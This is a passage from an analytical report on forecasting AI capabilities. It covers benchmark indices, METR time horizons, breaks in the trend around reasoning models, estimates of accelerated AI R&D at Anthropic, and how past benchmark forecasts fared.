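Of the 38 benchmarks in the index, 20 were excluded from the comparison because they shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified resembles METR's tasks more closely than most, but it predicted models' time horizons less accurately than assuming every model has the average horizon. Different test set-ups may explain this result, but it shows that a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

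FrontierMath had the highest reported figure, 0.97, but shared only about ten models with METR's data. If six of those were used to fit the line, four remained to test it, and four points can easily fall near a line by chance. Treated as a squared correlation from four points, 0.97 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to almost 1. It is also among the best of 18 results, and the best of many noisy results usually overstate the true fit. The six benchmarks that beat the index each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did.

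The conversion formula gives horizons in minutes, as METR's published figures confirm:

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's first suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Each figure is within about a third of METR's, a difference of less than three months of progress if horizons double every 131 days. Some of these models were probably used to fit the formula, so the match slightly overstates its accuracy. Claude's horizon is longer than its capability implies, while those of o3 and GPT-5 are shorter, which would make sense if Claude models are unusually good agents.

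The relationship also seems to have held for a while after the paper. The record ECI score in March 2026 was 158.6, which is about 3.0 on the paper's scale and implies a horizon of 11 hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the month before. The agreement is only approximate, because these are different models and METR's interval was very wide. At the November 2026 record of 174, the formula gives about 120 hours. Naam's objection applies to such estimates, since OpenAI and Google measured much shorter horizons in their own use.

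Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of 4.4 for October 2028, which converts to about 1,920 hours. They report this as 17 weeks, which makes sense only if they count all 168 hours in a week. Even then, 1,920 hours is 11 weeks, and 17 weeks would need a capability of 4.5, so rounding probably explains the remaining gap. METR counts working time, with about 167 hours to a month. In 40-hour weeks, the forecast is 48 weeks, or nearly a year of one person's work. A reader who took the 17 weeks as working time would understate the forecast by almost a factor of three.

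The conversion also magnifies every error in the index. An extra tenth of a unit lengthens the horizon by 45%, so modest differences in the trend lead to very different forecasts:

| Assumption about the trend | Capability in October 2028 | Horizon in hours | In forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes models from before 2023 | 3.8 | 210 | 5 |
| Low end of the slope's interval | 4.0 | 440 | 11 |
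| Central forecast | 4.4 | 1,920 | 48 |
| High end of the slope's interval | 4.7 | 5,800 | 145 |

The central figure is several hundred times longer than any horizon METR had measured when the paper appeared. Using the formula at that length requires assuming that whatever has linked exam scores to tasks of a few hours will also link them to year-long projects.

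## How much data a forecast needs and when trends break

Forecasters have thousands of AI exam scores, some data on tasks that take a few hours, and almost no data on year-long projects. The closer a measure comes to the question they care about, the fewer results they usually have to extrapolate from. A broad average draws on far more data, but it is less clear what that average measures.

### One task or the average of many

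In the 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen fitted S-shaped curves to models' scores against the logarithm of their training compute. He found that average scores over many tasks were much easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Drawing on Owen's work, Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is hardest before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

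Averaging helps because forecasts that are too high for some tasks partly cancel forecasts that are too low for others. Suppose a forecast for one task typically misses by 18 percentage points. If the misses on 25 tasks had nothing to do with one another, the forecast for their average would typically miss by 18 / √25, or 3.6 points. But a better training method raises scores on many tasks at once, so the misses partly coincide. With n tasks, a typical miss of s on each and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the typical miss for the average is

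s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| 25 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.7 | 9.9 |

If the errors on different tasks have a correlation of only 0.1, the first 25 tasks cut the error by almost two-thirds. Any number of additional tasks would remove less than one further point, because adding tasks can't reduce the part of the error that they all share.

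A forecaster who cares about one task can still use the average, by assuming that the gap between the task and the average will stay the same. The error then combines the 6.6-point miss on the average with any change in the gap. If these errors are independent, this method beats a direct forecast with an 18-point error as long as the gap typically changes by less than about 17 points. That wide margin helps explain why Pimpale and colleagues predicted exam scores better by using a general measure.

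Researchers can also forecast single tasks more accurately by collecting more detailed data about them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that most curves fitted to loss or compute extrapolate badly, and instead uses a measure derived from expert demonstrations of the target task. In a test on ten benchmarks, the researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of one model and predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. The task-specific measure did better than loss or compute on most benchmarks and about as well on the rest, probably because loss and compute are not specific to the task being forecast.

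*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups tasks whose scores rise with scale in a similar way, drops the groups that follow no predictable curve, and extrapolates the rest to estimate the full score. Existing methods had predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores acceptably on some test sets but badly on others, so a forecaster could not rely on them for a new test set.

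Forecast errors can be very small under controlled conditions. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a forecast for CORE, a composite benchmark. The researchers predicted the loss on the answers to 17 tasks from compute, converted each loss into accuracy, and combined the results. They forecast a score of 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865. But that model differed from the smaller models used for the forecast mainly in scale, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Forecasters of frontier AI also have to predict what happens when developers change how they build models.

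### How long a record has to be

A trend also needs enough time. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set records on the ECI. In Epoch AI's data, those records typically lie 1.2 points from the fitted line, which is about one month of progress. If the scatter is random and records keep arriving at the same rate, the yearly pace has roughly these standard errors:

| Length of the record | Record-setting models | Standard error, in points a year |
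|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 4 |
| 1 year | 7 or 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 15 | 0.5 |

Doubling the length of the record cuts the error in the estimated rate of progress by a factor of 2.8, because the longer record has more results, spread over more time. With six months of data, a forecaster can hardly tell a gain of 14 points a year from one of 20. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the change would show up after about half a year, but a 30% increase would take more than a year to establish. The real errors are probably larger, since related models tend to share measurement errors.

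For a narrow suite, the number of tasks near the best model's level matters most. METR (2026) enlarged its time-horizon suite by 34% and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. At a doubling time of 131 days, that cuts the upward uncertainty from about nine months of progress to five, a much larger reduction than adding a third more tasks at random would have achieved.

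A longer record improves a forecast only if the same process produced all of it. If the pace changed halfway through, the early data make the fitted line look more certain while pulling its slope away from the current rate.

### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues tested their index by fitting a straight line to the frontier up to September 2024 and comparing its forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the least favorable date they could, just as the first reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

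Adding more exams to the index would not have prevented this miss, because reasoning models improved on many tests for the same reason, and averaging does not remove an error that the tests share. Watching pretraining loss would not have helped either.

With later data, analysts can estimate how much the pace changed. This table gives three estimates in ECI points a year, with Ho and colleagues' units converted at 24 points each:

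| Analysis | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8.4 (0.352 units) | 16.5 (0.689 units) | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent because they use much the same scores. The December 2025 analysis covers 149 models over four years, but only 17 of them set records. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 (90% interval), and the date of the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines still fitted clearly better than one, by odds of roughly 6 to 1 or 13 to 1, depending on how heavily the comparison penalizes the extra complexity.

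Both analyses that estimated a date put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Even the late end of Epoch's interval falls before that release. The early date is probably a result of the method, so reasoning models could still have caused the break. The method requires the two lines to meet, so if capability jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster, the best pair of connected lines would bend before the jump.

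The September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, so it can show a jump. On September 12, 2024, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. The line for other models reaches only about 144 when extended to June 2026, while the record was 162.5.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold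 in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The trend in record capability can steepen in the same way when a company that is improving faster overtakes the leader.

### An alarm with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues also asked how soon a forecaster could detect a sudden acceleration, such as one that might follow if AI automated AI research. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily and then faster, along with benchmarks that became harder at a constant rate. Their detector estimated capabilities using only the simulated scores. It then fitted two connected lines to the frontier and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steep enough relative to the first.

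With moderate noise, a doubling of pace was detected within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half to four times the baseline. The size of the acceleration had little effect. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The detector's speed comes with frequent false alarms. It raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and this rate ranged from 14 to 54% depending on noise and the length of the record. If 10 of 100 periods contained a real doubling and the detector caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms among the other 90, so less than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt to look for other evidence.

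The method gives a ratio of 1.95 on the real history (see the table). This is below the threshold of 2, so the detector would have missed the clearest acceleration in the data.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared more kinds of acceleration. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, the test of machine-learning code for unusual datasets. To each measure Epoch fitted eight curves, where t is time and the other letters are constants:

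| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Line with at most one break | The data decide whether and where | A change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
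| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that multiplies |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model to the fit, predicted again, and repeated this to the end of the record. Epoch calls this expanding-window testing. Before running the tests, it had chosen errors over the following six months as the main criterion.

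The study repeated the tests with four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another included the main releases from three companies. The other two tracked the best score day by day, partly because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch also checked whether dropping a single data point, or a short stretch of days, changed the winner.

A single line predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index less well than accelerating curves did. Across all three, the best predictions came from separating reasoning models from the rest, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The split also benefits from hindsight, because an analyst in mid-2024 would not have known that models were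 about to divide into these two groups.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the single line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setting. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend.

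This exception matters for forecasts of transformative AI. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. A forecaster who applies the steeper trend to management or experimental design is assuming that progress sped up there too.

### Why six-month tests can't settle ten-year forecasts

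Curves that predict equally well over six months can give very different forecasts for later years. For example, suppose an invented index stands at 130, 140 and 154 in three successive years. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbolic curve can all pass exactly through these points. The first row of the table shows a straight line that continues the latest gain of 14 points a year.

| Continuation | 1 year later | 2 years later | 4 years later |
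|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 168 | 182 | 210 |
| Quadratic | 172 | 194 | 250 |
| Exponential | 174 | 201 | 293 |
| Hyperbolic | 175 | 210 | 490 |

After one year, the three accelerating curves are only three points apart, about as much as ordinary noise could produce. After four years, the hyperbolic forecast is almost twice the quadratic one, and after five years the hyperbolic forecast becomes infinite. To choose among the three curves, a forecaster needs a reason to expect one kind of growth.

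In one such argument, *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, expects horizons to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The post notes that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of the budget and developers expanded it tenfold a year, it would take up the whole budget in two years. After that it could grow only as fast as the budget itself. The mechanism is sensible, but METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

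### Claude Mythos Preview

The next possible break came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's index, the AECI, had risen by about 13.6 points a year across eight frontier Claude models. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it.

Anthropic's estimate of how much progress had sped up depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with a break at Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months before Mythos Preview. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from it whether the trend changed or there was a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line. Mythos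 Preview was also probably larger than earlier Claude models, and a one-time increase in size would raise its score without making the trend steeper afterwards.

The public index showed little evidence of a new trend over the following months. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 set the record in June at half a point above the existing trend line, and no model released by mid-August beat it. Epoch still described progress since the first reasoning models as linear.

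### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had access to better data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that Anthropic invited METR in while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

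METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly the ratio of 1.9 on the AECI, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could still read the trend as a single step at Mythos with no change of pace. Including the unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

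When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. A rough check on the public ECI gives a similar ratio. The record rose by 15 points a year from February 2024 to October 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. That is a ratio of 1.5, but it falls to 1.2 if the second period ends in June 2026, so much of the apparent acceleration comes from the latest model.

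Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Globaia, METR also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the index, but a forecaster who uses the factor of two is mostly trusting METR's interpretation of it.

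METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably helped start it in late 2025. Cotra explains why even doubling the rate of capability growth would require an enormous increase in researchers' output. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

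Better algorithms in turn require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power doesn't speed up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labor counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, tripling the rate would take about five times the labor instead of nine.

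### From a doubling to a date

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group infers that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate, five months earlier than in its scenario. It now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

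Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

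Agreement among these five methods is probably little better evidence than one method alone, because most of them depend on data from one company over little more than a year, so their errors are probably highly correlated. The staff reports are especially weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people rarely answer such questions accurately.

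The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration, measured in logarithms, its contribution to a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74, close to the project's number. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3, 2.4 for its high figure of 3, and 1.3 for the all-developer ratio of 1.4.

The February 2027 date also relies on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had thought unlikely. It comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times or more by November 2026, and before METR's report even the most aggressive version of the project's model gave that less than a 4% chance. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly, may have made errors, and could not firmly establish why their model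 had been wrong.

The public index should provide a partial test by May 2027. On Epoch AI's straight line, the record that month would be about 175, barely above the November 2026 record of 174. If the frontier instead advanced at twice the line's pace from November, the record would be about 188.

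## How past benchmark forecasts turned out

People have published benchmark forecasts since at least 2020, and the target dates for many of them have passed. Most of the well-documented forecasts were too low.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the scores of eight models of increasing size on tests in 11 categories, such as translation, reading and arithmetic. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used these scores to predict those of larger models. Finnveden rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0% and the highest attainable score as 100%, then fitted curves relating the scores to each model's loss. Finnveden also used OpenAI's published scaling results to estimate how much compute a lower loss would require.

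Most categories improved at similar rates. The exceptions included arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, probably because these are narrow skills that are easy once a model has learned the method. Finnveden gave every category equal weight. Weighting every test equally would have made the overall average bend sharply upward at the end, because arithmetic had ten tests, about twice as many as a typical category.

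Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, made it possible to check the forecasts in April 2022. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) reports that the average across categories was right on the trend, while individual categories were above or below it. In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, which used an estimated 60 times GPT-3's compute, though OpenAI had published only four of the relevant scores. One score was above its curve, one was on it and two were below, and the average was again on trend.

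This is the best result any broad measure has had, but the forecast predicts the score for a given amount of compute without predicting when anyone will use that much. Finnveden had also expected better algorithms to lift the newer models above the curve, so it was slightly disappointing that they landed on it. The weighting was arbitrary, as Finnveden admits, so a different choice could have moved the average off the trend.

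### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned dated forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture. These were the forecasts for June 30, 2022:

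| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The miss on MATH was 3.6 times as large as the miss on MMLU in percentage points, and more than four times as large in logits. That fits the argument for broad measures, since MMLU averages 57 subjects and MATH tests one.

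The forecast of 12.7% on MATH was too low only because of a single model, Minerva. The best score was about 7%, below the forecast, until the day the forecasts came due, when Minerva's developers announced that it had scored 50%.

In the second year, Hypermind's forecast was worse for MMLU than for MATH. In July 2022, its median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters had considered likely, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The 2023 MATH result of 69.6% was within their range. Over the two years, Hypermind missed badly twice on MMLU, the broad test, and once on MATH, the narrow one.

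Steinhardt's own forecasts from July 2022 did better. The results were at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The MATH forecast was therefore slightly too high, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents both results as further cases of underestimated progress.

Steinhardt also compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events, in a forecasting tournament held that year. The experts' forecasts looked better. At first, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. The experts may have heard about Minerva in time. If so, part of their advantage came from knowing the current score, which anyone can look up.

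### Benchmarks and real-world measures in 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents, who answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later analyzed the results:

| Measure | Before the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
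| RE-Bench (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

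The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were nearly exact, but the survey's timing made forecasting somewhat easier. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. On both benchmarks, more than half of the rise that people were trying to predict had happened before the survey closed.

A smaller group did much worse on one of the same questions. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 15 people answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median forecast was 65.7%, but the result was 40.7%, below even their lower quartile of 52%.

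Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some respondents said only that the test looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Forecasting the best published result unavoidably means predicting what companies will publish as well as what their models can do.

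The real-world forecasts were less accurate, with errors in both directions. Revenue was almost double the forecast, while the forecast for public concern was about three times too high. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but actual revenue at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result. Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on real-world measures partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

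### The LEAP panel

The most systematic record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel of more than 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. The institute decides in advance how it will resolve each question and pays more for accurate answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, much longer than people usually spend on a poll.

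Only 23% of the experts on the LEAP panel expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, had been more optimistic than most of its members. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

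Some of that error may come from the 43% of problems that Epoch AI found faulty in the original FrontierMath, before it issued a corrected version. A score of 94% would hardly be possible on the original, so Todd is probably comparing a forecast for the old version with a result on the new one. If the highest possible score on the old version was 57%, a forecast of 32% on it is equivalent to 56% on the new one. The forecast was still far too low, but by 38 points rather than 62.

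The same correction would have greatly improved a simple trend forecast. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. Extending that gain for nine months gives these predictions for September 2026:

| Method | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Constant gain in logits, ceiling of 100% | 55% |
| Constant gain in logits, ceiling of 57%, result on the corrected test | 86% |

No one in 2025 could have made the second forecast, because the faults came to light later. But Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* hinted at fast progress to come. The best single run solved 29% of the problems, but 57% were solved at least once across all models and runs. If models can solve a problem occasionally, their successors can probably solve it more often.

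LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

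These figures are less dramatic than they sound. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two. The 95% interval for five out of 15 is about 15% to 58%, so the result was almost certainly better than the forecast, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much. The reader added that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems that AI models had solved.

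Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon on METR's measure by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

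Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, almost exactly METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, so the median expert was in effect extending the older, slower trend. The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, and the median answer was 2030. Together, the two answers imply that the horizon would double every seven months until December and then take about three years to double again. METR's data showed no sign of such a slowdown.

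### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest miss in the record was a forecast of a mathematical achievement rather than a benchmark score. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

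LEAP's experts came closer but also expected much slower progress than occurred. They gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

Surveys of researchers may be least reliable for distant events. Sarma and colleagues report that the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. One year of AI progress could hardly justify such a large revision if the earlier date had been well founded. Respondents are experts in building AI, but few have practice predicting when it will reach milestones or later learn how accurate their answers were.

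### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

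No model had yet been measured at 24 hours, but the forecast looked wrong because so much of the year remained. Starting from 12 hours in mid-February, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by December at METR's original doubling time, and about 65 hours if it doubled every 131 days, as METR found for models since 2023. Only the faster rate would put the result outside Cotra's range. The 12-hour starting value was also very uncertain.

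Cotra also made ten predictions about particular achievements. Five were tasks that AI had an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five were harder tasks with a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI would complete about five of the ten. *Hurtling through 2026* gives the position in mid-August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Done: hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Arguably done: a paper fit for a top journal |
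| Playing games | Done: a Pokémon game | Not done |
| Making games | Probably done: a simple visual novel | Not done |
| Video | Close: a coherent four-minute film | Possible by December |
| Logistics | Unclear: a child's birthday party | Far off: a wedding for 100 guests |

With more than four months left, AI had clearly completed two of the tasks and arguably two more. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that milestones were arriving on average 30 to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted, with mathematics well ahead of schedule and logistics and video roughly on schedule. Cotra warns that the tasks are easier for AI than most work, because tasks that are easy to specify make good predictions but also suit AI systems.

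### Forecasts that were too fast

Progress has fallen short of some forecasts too. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. The median forecast from the AI Digest's respondents, 88%, was also too high.

Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that faulty problems explained it. But OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling near 84% for a model with no inside knowledge, which is below both forecasts. The shortfall is therefore only weak evidence that AI itself progressed more slowly than people expected.

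*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026) is the forecasters' own assessment of all the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take nine months took about 14. Most of their qualitative predictions, such as coding agents that were useful but unreliable, were on schedule.

The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, they averaged within categories, such as benchmarks and revenue, before averaging across them. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The scenario's authors also meant it to describe the single most likely course of events, which they thought would be faster than their median forecast.

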